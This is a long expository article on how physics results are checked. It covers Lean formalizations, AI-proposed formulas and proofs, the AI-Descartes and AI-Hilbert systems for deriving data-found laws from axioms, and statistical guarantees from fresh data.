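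In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². J₄ is zero only when k₁ = 1. Since k has length at most 1, k₂ must then be 0, so J₂ is also 0 and the test is satisfied. For nearby directions k = (cos t, −sin t, 0), with t small and positive, the potential's lowest value is −sin²t / (4(1 − cos t)²). This is about −100 at t = 0.1 and about −10,000 at t = 0.01, and it falls without limit as t approaches 0.

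This slip, easy to make in prose, is hard to make in Lean because the formal definition of stability begins "there exists a c such that for all field values". Anyone trying to prove the test sufficient therefore has to produce one c that works for all of them.

Tooby-Smith took as inputs the two field vectors at a single point of spacetime, the standard formula for the potential, and the definition of stability. The Lean code uses these to prove the counterexample and a corrected condition, which requires a number c ≥ 0 such that J₄ ≥ 0 in every direction and J₂² ≤ 4cJ₄ wherever J₂ is negative. Nobody knows whether an equivalent condition without c exists, which would be easier to use. Tooby-Smith rejects Theorem 1 of the 2006 paper because it reworks the faulty test, but does not formally refute it separately.

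As far as Tooby-Smith knows, this is the first non-trivial error in a research-level physics paper found by formalization. The paper was also among the first that anyone had tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith had chosen it because a mistake seemed unlikely. This suggests that the literature contains many more errors, which is worrying. We can't estimate how many from one paper, and this error has had little effect. It concerns potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many authors look only at the J₄ part, for which the 2006 conclusions stand.

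### Telling quantum states apart

The generalized quantum Stein's lemma had a troubled history before anyone formalized it. Suppose a laboratory receives n quantum systems and wants to know whether they are in the promised state ρ or a less useful one, such as a state without entanglement. If the laboratory fixes the acceptable chance of wrongly rejecting ρ, then with the best test the chance of wrongly accepting ρ shrinks roughly like e^(−nR) as n grows. The lemma gives the rate R in terms of relative entropy, a measure of how distinguishable two states are.

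The original proof of the generalized quantum Stein's lemma dates from 2010, and researchers noticed a gap in it more than a decade later. Hayashi and Yamasaki gave a new proof in 2024. Meiburg, Lessa and Soldati (2025) translated it into Lean in *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* and found smaller flaws. Hayashi and Yamasaki had subtracted one relative entropy from another, although relative entropy can be infinite and ∞ − ∞ has no value. They had also claimed that an argument that improves a sequence of states step by step could start from any sequence, but it needs one for which a certain relative entropy is finite. Meiburg and colleagues repaired both steps without changing the result.

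Their choice of definition mattered more than either repair. Lean's library often assigns a junk value to an otherwise undefined expression, so 1/0, for example, equals 0. Textbooks make relative entropy 0 for two identical states and infinite when ρ can produce an outcome that the other state never produces. Under Lean's convention it would be 0 in both cases, so the code would have treated sharply different states as if they were the same, and the theorem would have been about a different quantity. Meiburg and colleagues therefore let relative entropy take the value ∞, which made the proofs harder. They point out that they couldn't have caught the bad subtraction otherwise.

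In October 2025, the proof by Meiburg and colleagues still relied on several standard facts that they had stated in Lean without proof. The most substantial was the data processing inequality, according to which no physical process can make two quantum states easier to tell apart. Kasaura, Tsukamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-Quantum*, proved a general form of it in July and described it as the last component the lemma needed. They represent quantum states as abstract operators, while the earlier project used matrices, so using their result in the earlier proof requires some translation. Both projects cover only finite-dimensional systems, such as collections of qubits. The earlier project did not cover the second half of Hayashi and Yamasaki's paper, which applies the lemma to a "second law" for quantum resources.

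Kasaura and colleagues divided the argument into small statements themselves and then used AI to find proofs of them.

### A quantum field that exists

Quantum field theory describes particles as excitations of fields. Physicists calculate with it by averaging over all possible configurations of a field, but the usual formula requires a uniform measure over those configurations, and no such measure exists. This raises the question of whether the theory describes any mathematical object.

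In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to study the simplest case in quantum field theory, the free scalar field, whose particles have mass but never affect one another. They constructed the field as a probability measure, using a four-dimensional Euclidean space that treats time as another direction of space, and proved that it satisfies five conditions due to Glimm and Jaffe. One condition is that the field's statistics don't change under rotations and shifts. Another, reflection positivity, is needed for probabilities to be non-negative after the return to ordinary time.

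Physicists call these conditions axioms, but Douglas and colleagues proved them for a particular object rather than declaring them with Lean's `axiom` command. This is the same kind of step as giving a particle with mass 1 and velocity 0 as an example, and it shows that the conditions don't contradict each other, assuming Lean's own logic is consistent.

The first release by Douglas and colleagues assumed three mathematical theorems without proof. The group and other contributors have since proved or avoided all three, so the result now depends only on Lean and Mathlib. The work took nine months with publicly available coding assistants, which improved noticeably during that time. The group chose the Glimm–Jaffe approach largely because Mathlib covers probability well and has much less on operators on Hilbert spaces, which the more traditional formulation uses.

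The formalization doesn't include the theorem, proved on paper in the 1970s, that carries a Euclidean field back to ordinary spacetime. It also doesn't include any interacting field, and experiments depend on interactions because a detector can't register a particle that never affects anything else.

### From gas readings to surface area

Chemists estimate the internal surface area of a porous material by measuring how much gas sticks to it as the pressure rises. The usual method, BET, takes its name from Brunauer, Emmett and Teller and assumes that gas molecules settle on the surface in layers. Let x be the pressure as a fraction of the pressure at which the gas condenses, and v the amount of gas on the material. According to the model:

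x / (v(1 − x)) = 1/(v₁c) + x·(c − 1)/(v₁c)

Here v₁ is the amount of gas that fills one layer, and c reflects how strongly the first layer binds. The right-hand side is linear in x, and its slope and intercept add up to 1/v₁. So a chemist can fit a line to the readings, work out v₁, and multiply the number of molecules in one layer by the area each covers to get the surface area.

Ugwuanyi, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *LeanBET*, wrote this analysis as a program in Lean and proved statements about its main steps, including rearranging the equation, listing the pressure ranges in which a line might fit, fitting the line, and selecting the final range. The proofs are about exact real numbers, but the program runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. To see whether the rounding mattered, they compared the program with an established one called BETSI. The two agreed to machine precision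 on 18 of 19 materials and differed slightly on the other, the porous compound UiO-66.

The comparison with BETSI tests the program but doesn't prove it correct, and a program that agrees with BETSI will share any poor choice of pressure range. The formal statements also take the readings and the model as given. If the gas fills narrow pores instead of forming layers, the calculation will still return a precise number, but it won't be the surface area. Even so, this project is the closest of these to the laboratory, and it rules out some mundane errors, such as a slip in the algebra between the readings and the reported area.

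### Who vouches for a definition?

All of these results depend on definitions of terms such as energy, stability and relative entropy, and a kernel can't check whether those definitions are correct. Krippendorf and colleagues describe two ways people come to trust a definition. Trust by authority comes from review by someone other than the author. Trust by reuse comes from finding that other results that use the definition come out as expected and that test lemmas reveal no problems.

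Fast AI formalization removes almost all of the first kind of trust. It produces huge repositories of definitions that no human has checked, and people become overconfident because the code compiles. People feel little pressure to read a proof that arrives quickly, and the time its author saved becomes work for whoever maintains the library. An AI reviewer helps somewhat, but people then have to trust the reviewer.

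An AI system's speed can also strengthen trust in a definition, because the system can write many lemmas that test the definition within minutes, and the kernel checks every one. The mistaken definition of kinetic energy as mv² passed the non-negativity theorem, but it fails a better check, that a particle's kinetic energy should change at a rate equal to force times velocity. If the velocity v changes at the rate a, then mv²/2 changes at the rate mav, which is the force ma times v, while mv² changes at the rate 2mav. The formula mv²/2 + m would pass this check, since the mass is constant, but would fail a second check that a particle at rest has no kinetic energy.

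A system that writes both a definition and its checks may choose checks that the definition passes. A hundred lemmas like non-negativity would give less assurance than the one lemma about force and velocity. It is safer to take the checks from a textbook before anyone writes the definition.

Physlib, a shared Lean library for physics, tries to support both kinds of trust. It combines two earlier libraries, PhysLean and Lean-QuantumInfo, which grew up around the work on Stein's lemma. Contributors pick a starting point, such as the formula for the Higgs potential, and derive consequences from it, rather than trying to reduce physics to a single set of axioms. Somebody else may later derive that starting point from a deeper theory. The core library has strict review, while a separate section called PhyslibAlpha has lighter review. The Mathlib Initiative pays reviewers for Mathlib, but Physlib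 has no such support. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that libraries like Physlib should be central to the field. They aren't neutral, since one of them, Tooby-Smith, started Physlib and another, Sarra, works for a company that builds AI tools for formalization.

Benchmarks for AI systems in formal physics don't settle the question of definitions. AxQM, which Yin and colleagues released in September 2026, tests whether systems can find proofs within a library of finite-dimensional quantum mechanics, and a benchmark from July does much the same for quantum algorithms. A high score shows that a system can prove statements someone else has written, which is the task where its output needs the least trust. Krippendorf and colleagues report that the latest general-purpose models and agents now tend to beat specialized provers that get a single attempt. They find AI less reliable at writing definitions,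 where it may add a convenient assumption or define a narrower object than intended. It is weaker still at organizing a library, where it puts results in the wrong place and proves lemmas that are already there.

### A gluon formula that people checked by hand

Physicists can also accept an AI system's derivation without a proof assistant. In February 2026 Guevara, Lupsasca, Skinner and Strominger, with Kevin Weil of OpenAI, posted *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*. Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. An amplitude is a number from which physicists calculate the probability of a particular collision. Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, labelled plus and minus. Physicists had generally assumed that when exactly one gluon is minus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. The paper shows that the usual argument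 for this fails when the gluons' momenta align in certain ways.

The human authors worked out the first few cases by hand, and GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model, guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI model produced a proof. The authors then checked the formula by hand with a standard recursion that builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones, and confirmed that it behaves correctly when one gluon's energy goes to zero. The recursion is the stronger check, because a wrong formula could still behave correctly in that limit.

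Readers who don't repeat the calculation have to take it on trust, but any specialist can repeat it because the argument is short and public. The result has no immediate consequence for experiments. The special alignments require complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions, so no collider can produce them.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind the strong force, is much harder to check. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks for a proof that a non-trivial quantum version of the theory exists in four dimensions and has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest excitation has a mass greater than zero. A solution would give physicists a rigorous foundation where they now rely on computer simulations, approximations and experimental evidence. It would hardly change their confidence in the theory, because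 its predictions already match the data.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory exists. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a "shepherding committee" of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it. The same day, OpenAI published its model's output on two other problems, the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

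Caution is reasonable, since OpenAI had withdrawn three flawed papers earlier that month. But experts can take years to referee a proof this long, and while it stays secret, nobody outside the committee can look for mistakes. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, as they can with the gluon formula, or run a Lean file, as they could with the Riemann Hypothesis.

A Lean version of the Yang–Mills result would help a great deal, but it would leave more for people to judge than the Riemann Hypothesis did. The Riemann Hypothesis can be stated in two lines because Mathlib already defined the zeta function. To state the Yang–Mills result, someone would first have to define in Lean what counts as a quantum Yang–Mills theory. Douglas and colleagues describe several rival sets of conditions for a quantum field theory, and they needed nine months to formalize a field with no interactions. The word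 "non-trivial" in the prize problem also matters, because without it a theory in which nothing interacts might qualify. Proving existence without a mass gap would solve only part of the problem.

At the start of November the proof was still unreleased, and the committee had not endorsed it.

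## Can a law found in data be checked against known theory?

Physicists rarely accept a formula just because it fits the data. They also try to derive it from well-tested laws, just as Kepler's third law can be derived from Newton's law of gravitation. Two systems automate this for formulas that a computer has found in measurements. AI-Descartes (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2023, *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*) finds formulas first and then tries to prove them. AI-Hilbert, released a year later, uses measurements and theory together. Neither check depends on whether a person or a computer proposed the formula.

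### Candidates from data, proofs from theory

AI-Descartes takes as input measurements, axioms for the background theory, a list of allowed operations such as + and √, and limits on a formula's error and complexity. People choose the axioms, and the method assumes they are consistent and complete, so that they determine a single answer for the quantity of interest.

A symbolic regression module searches for formulas that fit the measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula of fixed shape, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also varies the shape. AI-Descartes tries a list of shapes (one term, a sum of two terms, the root of a sum and so on), and for each one an optimizer looks for the exponents and constants that give the smallest squared error. The experiments stopped at a nesting depth of three. With five operations, there are 60 shapes at that depth,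 4,485 at four and over ten million at five.

KeYmaera X, an automated theorem prover that combines logic with the algebra of real numbers, then tries to prove each candidate from the axioms. It may succeed, find a counterexample, or run out of time. When it succeeds, it reports only that the candidate is provable, according to the preprint *AI Descartes* (Cornelio, Dash and colleagues, 2021). It gives no proof object like Lean's, so a reader has to trust the prover and the algebra software it relies on.

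### When does a formula follow from a theory?

Call the axioms B and the candidate y = f(x). The candidate is derivable if

B → y = f(x)

that is, if any values that satisfy the axioms also satisfy the formula. This standard is too strict for formulas that come from measurements.

An electric charge q moving at speed v around a circle of radius r acts as a small magnet. Its strength, the magnetic moment μ, is the current times the area of the circle. The current is qv/(2πr) and the area is πr², so μ = qvr/2. Symbolic regression might return μ = 0.5022qvr instead, and an error of this size is not unusual. Cornelio and colleagues made test data from 81 formulas in Richard Feynman's physics lectures by taking ten points for each and adding 1% error. With such data, a fitted constant is typically off by about 0.3%, and 0.5022 is 0.44% too high.

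A prover has to reject the formula 0.5022qvr because the axioms give exactly 0.5 when q, v and r are all 1. More computing time would not change this. Regression almost never finds a constant exactly, so a strict test would reject nearly every formula with a fitted constant, including the good ones.

One remedy is to replace the fitted numbers with unknowns and ask whether some choice of them works. A formula is derivable up to numerical constants if

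∃ c₁, …, cₙ such that B → y = f(x; c₁, …, cₙ)

For the magnet, μ = c·qvr follows from the axioms with c = 1/2. The constants must stay the same for all measurements, because almost any formula would pass if they could change with x. However, this test no longer checks the fitted value, so a regression that returned 50qvr would pass too. The looser test therefore suits constants that the theory leaves open, such as properties of a material, but not the 1/2 here, which the theory fixes.

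The other remedy is to measure how far the candidate is from what the theory implies. Let f_B be the function that the axioms determine. The distance is the largest relative error over a set S of conditions:

β(f) = max over x in S of |f(x) − f_B(x)| / |f_B(x)|

The error for 0.5022qvr is 0.44% everywhere. Replacing f_B(x) with the measured values gives the ordinary error on the data, ε(f). The set S may contain just the measured points or the whole range between them. Using the whole range is more informative because it includes conditions that nobody measured.

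The program can calculate β without a written formula for f_B. It sets an error bound, say 1%, and the prover tries to show from the axioms that the candidate stays within it. The program then tightens or loosens the bound until it has determined the distance to within 0.0001.

### Kepler's third law from planets and stars

The background theory for Kepler's third law describes two bodies, with masses m₁ and m₂, that circle their common centre of mass at distances d₁ and d₂:

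- centre of mass: m₁d₁ = m₂d₂
- distance between the bodies: d = d₁ + d₂
- gravitational force: F_g = Gm₁m₂/d²
- centrifugal force: F_c = m₂d₂w², where w is the angular speed
- balance of forces: F_g = F_c
- period: p = 2π/w

The masses, the distances and the period must also be positive.

The derivation is short. The equations for the centre of mass and the distance give d₂ = m₁d/(m₁ + m₂). Setting the forces equal and cancelling m₂ gives w² = Gm₁/(d²d₂), which is G(m₁ + m₂)/d³. Since p = 2π/w,

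p² = 4π²d³ / (G(m₁ + m₂))

In units of years, astronomical units and solar masses, 4π²/G equals 1, so the law for a planet much lighter than the Sun orbiting it becomes P² = a³. The axioms assume circular orbits, so this proof doesn't cover ellipses. A longer derivation from Newton's laws gives the same formula for ellipses, with the semi-major axis in place of d.

The data came in three sets: the eight planets of the solar system, the same planets plus twelve planets that orbit two other stars, and a few double stars. The table shows some of the candidates, with the largest relative error in each case. Periods are in thousands of days for the planets and in years for the double stars.

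| Data | Candidate for p | Error on the data | Distance from theory, measured points | Distance from theory, whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar system | √(0.1319d³) | 0.64% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| Solar system | √(0.1316(d³ + d)) | 175% | 175% | 176% |
| With other planets | √(0.1319d³/m₁) | 8.2% | 0.52% | 0.52% |
| With other planets | √(m₁²m₂³/d + 0.1319d³/m₁) | 16% | 11% | over 55,000% |
| Double stars | 1/(d²m₁²) + 1/(dm₂²) − m₁³m₂² + √(0.4787d³/m₂ + d²m₂²) | 0.15% | 0.50% | prover timed out |
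| Double stars | √(d³/(0.9967m₁ + m₂)) | 0.53% | 0.08% | 0.20% |

None of the candidate laws can be strictly derived from the known theory. The best one for the solar system gives the Earth a year of 363 days. The regression minimizes the absolute error, so the outer planets, with periods of up to 59,800 days, largely determine the constant. The second candidate is much less accurate near the Sun, giving Mercury a period of 242 days instead of 88.

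The law found depends on what varies in the data. All eight planets orbit the same star, so the solar formula contains no mass, and the periods it predicts around a star of 0.08 solar masses would be about 3.5 times too short. With data from three stars, the formula includes the star's mass, m₁. It includes the second body's mass, m₂, only when the data include double stars, where both masses are large.

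AI-Descartes detects such gaps by extending the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten and recalculating the formula's distance from the theory. The formula √(0.1319d³/m₁) fails this test for m₁. A star of 0.008 solar masses would be only about eight times as heavy as Jupiter, so the mass of a planet as heavy as Jupiter, which the formula omits, would change the period by about 6%.

The double-star example is the best argument for the method. The long formula is more than three times as accurate on the data as the short one, so anyone choosing by fit alone would pick it. But only the short formula is close to Kepler's law, with 0.9967 where the law has 1.

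Comparing the two kinds of error can also expose a bad measurement. The formula for planets of several stars is 8.2% off the data but only 0.52% off the theory. The 8.2% comes from one planet, the outermost of the star Trappist-1. Newton's theory gives it a period of 20.4 days for the listed distance and stellar mass, but the measured period is 18.8 days. The most likely cause is an error in the listed distance or mass.

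Someone still has to check the axioms as typed. The published encoding for the planets sets π to 3.14, which makes every derived period 0.05% too short. With a more accurate π, the reported distance of 0.52% becomes 0.57%. The error does no harm here, but the prover could not have detected it.

### Moving clocks

According to relativity, a moving clock runs slow. The standard derivation uses a pulse of light bouncing between two mirrors a distance d apart, so one tick takes 2d/c. If the mirrors move sideways at speed v, the light travels a longer, slanted path, and the tick stretches by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

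The data were seven atomic-clock measurements at speeds up to 36 metres per second, at which a moving clock slows by about seven parts in 10¹⁵. AI-Descartes did not recover the square-root formula. One of its candidates was −0.00563v², in units of 10⁻¹⁵, which stays within 2% of relativity up to 10⁸ metres per second, a third of the speed of light. A rival formula, v/(1 + 0.00689v) − v, has a smaller squared error on the measurements but stays within 2% of relativity only up to 38 metres per second.

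The data do not distinguish the two formulas at high speed. Relativity and the experiments that support it are the reason to trust −0.00563v² at a million times the measured speeds.

The researchers also tried a rival set of axioms, in which light behaves like a ball thrown from a moving cart and picks up the cart's sideways speed. The prover confirmed that these axioms are consistent. They imply no slowdown, and every candidate differs from that prediction by more than one part in 10¹⁵, even within the measured range. So data can count against a set of axioms, provided someone has written down an alternative.

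### Gas on a surface

Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface is a simpler relative of the BET model. The surface has S₀ sites, each of which holds at most one molecule. Molecules land at a rate proportional to the pressure p and the number of empty sites, and leave at a rate proportional to the number of occupied ones. In equilibrium the rates are equal, so with q occupied sites

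k_ads · p · (S₀ − q) = k_des · q

and therefore q = p/(c₁p + c₂), where c₁ = 1/S₀ and c₂ = k_des/(k_ads·S₀).

The theory leaves S₀ and the two rate constants open because they depend on the material, so derivability up to constants is the right test here. For methane on mica, regression returned p/(0.00927p + 0.0759), and KeYmaera X proved that a formula of this form follows from the axioms. The proof also depends on every axiom. When Cornelio and colleagues removed the axiom for the rate at which molecules leave the surface, the software produced a counterexample in which q is 1 and Langmuir's formula gives 2/3.

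A competing formula, (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888p² + 0.118p), fits the methane data better, with a largest error of 4.9% against 12.6%. But it predicts a negative amount of gas at pressures below about 0.41, which is lower than any pressure Langmuir measured.

A provable formula can still be wrong, as the results for isobutane on silicalite, a porous crystal, show. Regression again returned a formula with Langmuir's shape, and the prover again accepted it, but it was the worst fit of the seven candidates, with an error of up to 51%. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that all sites are alike, which does not hold here.

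Two longer formulas, with errors of up to 10% and 14%, match a theory with two kinds of site. The prover timed out on both, and the researchers proved their shape by hand. Solving for the constants of the better formula gives capacities of about 0.82 for strongly binding sites and 0.92 for weakly binding sites.

### Certificates

AI-Descartes uses the theory only after the regression has finished, so it can't find the right formula if the regression didn't include it among the candidates. *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2024) combines both steps in one optimization problem. The method requires every axiom and every law to be a polynomial equation or inequality, but it produces an algebraic certificate that anyone can check.

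A small example shows what a certificate is. The power that heats a wire is P = IV, where I is the current and V the voltage, and Ohm's law gives V = IR, where R is the resistance. Write both as expressions that equal zero, multiply the second by I and add:

(P − IV) + I·(V − IR) = P − I²R

The voltage cancels. Both brackets on the left are zero, so the right side is zero too, which means P = I²R. The certificate consists of the multipliers, 1 and I. Finding suitable multipliers can be hard, but checking them only takes multiplying out the brackets. Lean can do that as well:

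```lean
theorem heating (P I V R : ℝ) (power : P = I * V) (ohm : V = I * R) :
    P = I ^ 2 * R := by
  linear_combination power + I * ohm
```

In general, if the axioms are h₁ = 0, …, h_l = 0, a certificate for the law q = 0 is a list of polynomials β₁, …, β_l with

q = β₁h₁ + … + β_l·h_l

Axioms that are inequalities need multipliers that are sums of squares, because these are never negative and so can't reverse an inequality.

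With a complete set of axioms, AI-Hilbert sometimes needs no data. One such case is the speed u of a fluid at distance r from the centre of a pipe with radius R and length L, where μ is the viscosity and Δp the pressure drop. Here g stands for the pressure gradient, and c₀ and c₂ are unknown coefficients:

| Axiom | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| u − c₀ − c₂r² = 0 (the speed is a quadratic function of r) | 4rLμ |
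| 4c₂μr − rg = 0 (simplified Navier–Stokes equation) | L(r² − R²) |
| c₀ + c₂R² = 0 (the fluid is at rest at the wall) | 4rLμ |
| Lg + Δp = 0 (the pressure falls steadily) | r³ − rR² |

Multiplying out and adding cancels every term containing c₀, c₂ or g, which leaves 4rLμu − rΔp(R² − r²) = 0, the textbook law for flow in a pipe.

A harder case is the law for the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. Setting up the problem took four hours on a machine with 640 gigabytes of memory, and solving it took under seven seconds. The certificate has three multipliers. Two earlier programs that work from data alone had failed to find this law, but AI-Hilbert had an advantage over them because it started from axioms that already contained most of the physics.

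The published certificate for Kepler's third law doesn't balance when multiplied out. The paper gives one axiom as F_c − F_g = 0, but the certificate works only with F_g − F_c = 0. The certificate for time dilation needs more corrections, because two axioms contain mistakes and one multiplier lacks a factor. Both laws do follow from the corrected axioms, so these look like errors in writing up the results. They are a good reason to check certificates with a proof kernel before publication.

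### Wrong axioms and missing ones

A contradictory set of axioms implies every formula, so every formula would be at distance zero from it. AI-Hilbert deals with this by limiting how many axioms a derivation may use and choosing the subset whose law best fits the data. Cory-Wright and colleagues tested it on Kepler's third law by adding a wrong axiom to five correct ones. The wrong axiom was AI-Descartes's formula for the planets of several stars, which ignores the second body's mass, m₂. Given data on four double stars and a limit of five axioms, AI-Hilbert left out the wrong axiom and derived the correct law.

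The test was easier than it sounds because the limit of five axioms meant the system had to drop one. In the time-dilation test, the researchers also required it to drop one of two named axioms, either relativity's or the one with the ball on the cart. A scientist with twenty plausible assumptions wouldn't know how many are wrong, and several subsets might fit the data equally well.

When an axiom is missing, data have to make up for it. AI-Hilbert then minimizes a weighted sum

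(misfit to the data) + λ × (distance from the theory)

where λ is a number that the user picks. The distance here differs from AI-Descartes's. It is the size of the coefficients left over when the axioms can't quite produce the formula, so it doesn't translate directly into an error in days or metres.

Without the centre-of-mass axiom, AI-Hilbert needed 46 data points to recover Kepler's law, and without any axioms it needed 71. With fewer points, it returned wrong formulas that still fitted the data almost perfectly. The points were simulated from the true law with no noise, so more real measurements would probably be needed.

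### A law that corrects the theory

Every law in these tests was known in advance, and people who knew it chose the axioms. The tests show that the systems can find a derivation when given the axioms it needs, but not how they would handle a law that nobody has seen.

A deeper limit would remain even with perfect software, because a derivation can't give a formula more support than the theory itself has. Suppose that in 1900 someone had collected precise orbits for many planets, and regression had returned Einstein's formula for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit. The formula would have failed completely when checked against Newton's axioms. Newton's theory predicts no such turning for a single planet, so calculating the relative distance would involve dividing by zero. The verdict "not derivable" would have been correct, but it would have counted against an important formula in physics.

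A large distance from theory therefore has two readings, a bad candidate or a bad theory. Someone who faces such a conflict can work through a few options, roughly from cheap to expensive:

- Look at individual data points, as with the outermost planet of Trappist-1.
- Narrow the claim to the range where data and theory agree.
- Write down a rival set of axioms and compare both with the data, as with the moving clocks.
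- Let the data choose which axioms to drop, as AI-Hilbert does.
- Look for an axiom that nobody has written down yet.

Dropping an axiom doesn't supply a better one, but what is left over after a failed derivation may hint at one. In the wire example without Ohm's law, subtracting P − IV from P − I²R leaves I(V − IR), which is the missing law times I. However, the smallest leftover by AI-Hilbert's measure is ½P + ½IV − I²R, in which Ohm's law is much harder to spot. Cornelio and colleagues list the automatic search for missing axioms as future work.

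Sometimes a conflict identifies the faulty assumption by itself. Cory-Wright and colleagues use their method to derive a Bell inequality. Take three quantities A, B and C, each either +1 or −1. At least two of them must be equal, so

P(A = B) + P(A = C) + P(B = C) ≥ 1

Experiments on quantum particles violate inequalities of this kind. The arithmetic is beyond doubt, so physicists had to give up the assumption that all three quantities have a joint probability distribution.

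The user of these systems also chooses the axioms, the range S, the limit on axioms and λ. A user who adjusts these until a favourite formula ranks first has learned little. To guard against this, users need to fix their choices in advance and use fresh data.

### Since AI-Hilbert

In 2023 Cornelio and colleagues wrote that few axioms of natural science existed in machine-readable form and that tools for extracting them from textbooks were inadequate. The Lean libraries for physics have begun to fill that gap, but the work of connecting such libraries to systems that learn from data is unfinished. King wrote in August 2026 that the individual components of science can be automated and that the central problem is integration, including the integration of neural learning with logic and formal records.

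Researchers have also become stricter about what counts as finding a law. In *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation-finding programs, Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy on held-out data from the same range is misleading. A polynomial fitted to the first 35 minutes of an object's cooling can match that period closely and then predict that the object will get colder than the room. Testing on data from a new range may not be enough either, because x² and x² + log x are indistinguishable when x is large and the data are slightly noisy, although the extra term may matter scientifically. The benchmark therefore scores whether a program recovers the exact formula behind the data.

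Computing that score requires knowing the correct formula, so it can rate a program but can't confirm a new law. Language models also raise a problem that AI-Descartes and AI-Hilbert didn't have, because a model may have read the formula during training. Kahlmeyer and colleagues therefore keep their test formulas secret and generate them by a procedure that makes earlier publication unlikely. Kepler's third law, the main demonstration for both older systems, would be a nearly worthless test for a language model.

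## Which statistical tests hold no matter who proposed the theory?

In mathematics, it doesn't matter how someone arrived at a theorem once a kernel has accepted the proof. When a theory is tested against observations, how someone arrived at it can affect how much the data support it, and philosophers have argued since the 19th century about when and why.

### Prediction and accommodation

In this debate, a theory predicts an observation if its author didn't use the observation to build the theory, and accommodates it if the author did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the 1840s. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant.

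Patrick Maher's example from 1988 shows why Whewell's view is tempting. One person watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, recites the results, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same sequence of 100 before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. The theory and the evidence are the same in both cases, yet almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about one in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person is far more likely to have some reliable method than to have guessed.

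John Maynard Keynes thought that whether a theory was proposed before or after seeing the data was irrelevant in itself. He argued that people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other grounds for it, and those grounds provide the extra support.

John Worrall looks at which parts of a theory were set using the data. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so a physicist works it out from the bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits. Those fringes support the claim about the wavelength only if there is already reason to believe light is a wave. If the same wavelength then gives the right pattern for a single slit, that pattern supports the wave theory itself, because the physicist had nothing left to adjust.

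Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Measurements contain errors, and a curve flexible enough to pass through every point has fitted the errors too, so it will predict badly. In their example, Penny builds a theory on part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If we can see both theories, we can score each one by how well it fits, with a deduction for every adjustable parameter, and then how each was built adds no further evidence. If we can't see the theories, Penny's success is a sign that she didn't overfit.

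On both accounts, a theory's history is evidence of something else, such as spare parameters or a reliable method. That history is hard to use when a language model proposed the theory, because nobody can say which observations were in its training data. The history isn't needed if the proposer writes down the theory and the test before anyone collects the data, because the data then can't have shaped either one. A reader may still start with more confidence in a theory from a good source, but the test's error rates are the same for every source.

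The number of theories still matters. Suppose 1,024 programs each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses. One of them is certain to get all ten right, though it is no better at predicting tosses than the others, and anyone who hears only about that program will be misled.

### A guarantee from fresh data

Suppose a theory makes a prediction for each of n new observations, and we give each prediction a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). In the simplest scheme, a prediction scores 0 if it falls within an agreed tolerance and 1 if it misses. Let L̂ be the average loss on the n observations, and L the true average loss, which is what we would get from endlessly many observations of the same kind. If the observations are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

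L ≤ L̂ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Wassily Hoeffding proved this in 1963. The proof uses two facts.

The first is Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and its expected value is at most 1, the chance that it reaches K is at most 1/K. Otherwise, the cases at or above K would by themselves push the expected value over 1.

The second fact is that, for a single loss X and any positive number s, the expected value of e^(s(L−X)) is at most e^(s²/8). The logarithm of that expected value, as a function of s, starts at 0 with slope 0, and its second derivative is the variance of a quantity confined to an interval of length 1. Such a variance can't exceed 1/4, so integrating twice shows that the logarithm is at most s²/8.

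For independent observations, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. So the quantity

W = e^( s·n(L − L̂) − n·s²/8 )

is never negative and has expected value at most 1. By Markov's inequality, W reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. Whenever it doesn't, taking logarithms gives L − L̂ < ln(1/δ)/(sn) + s/8. The choice s = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n) makes the right side as small as possible, namely √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

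The proof uses only the theory's losses, so it applies equally to a theory from Kepler, a language model or a table of arbitrary numbers.

For example, suppose a formula for the orbital periods of asteroids misses on 300 of 10,000 newly measured ones, or 3%. With δ = 0.001, ln(1/δ) is about 6.9, so the margin is √(6.9/20,000), or about 0.019. We can therefore claim that the true miss rate is at most 4.9%, using a method that gives a false bound at most once in a thousand times.

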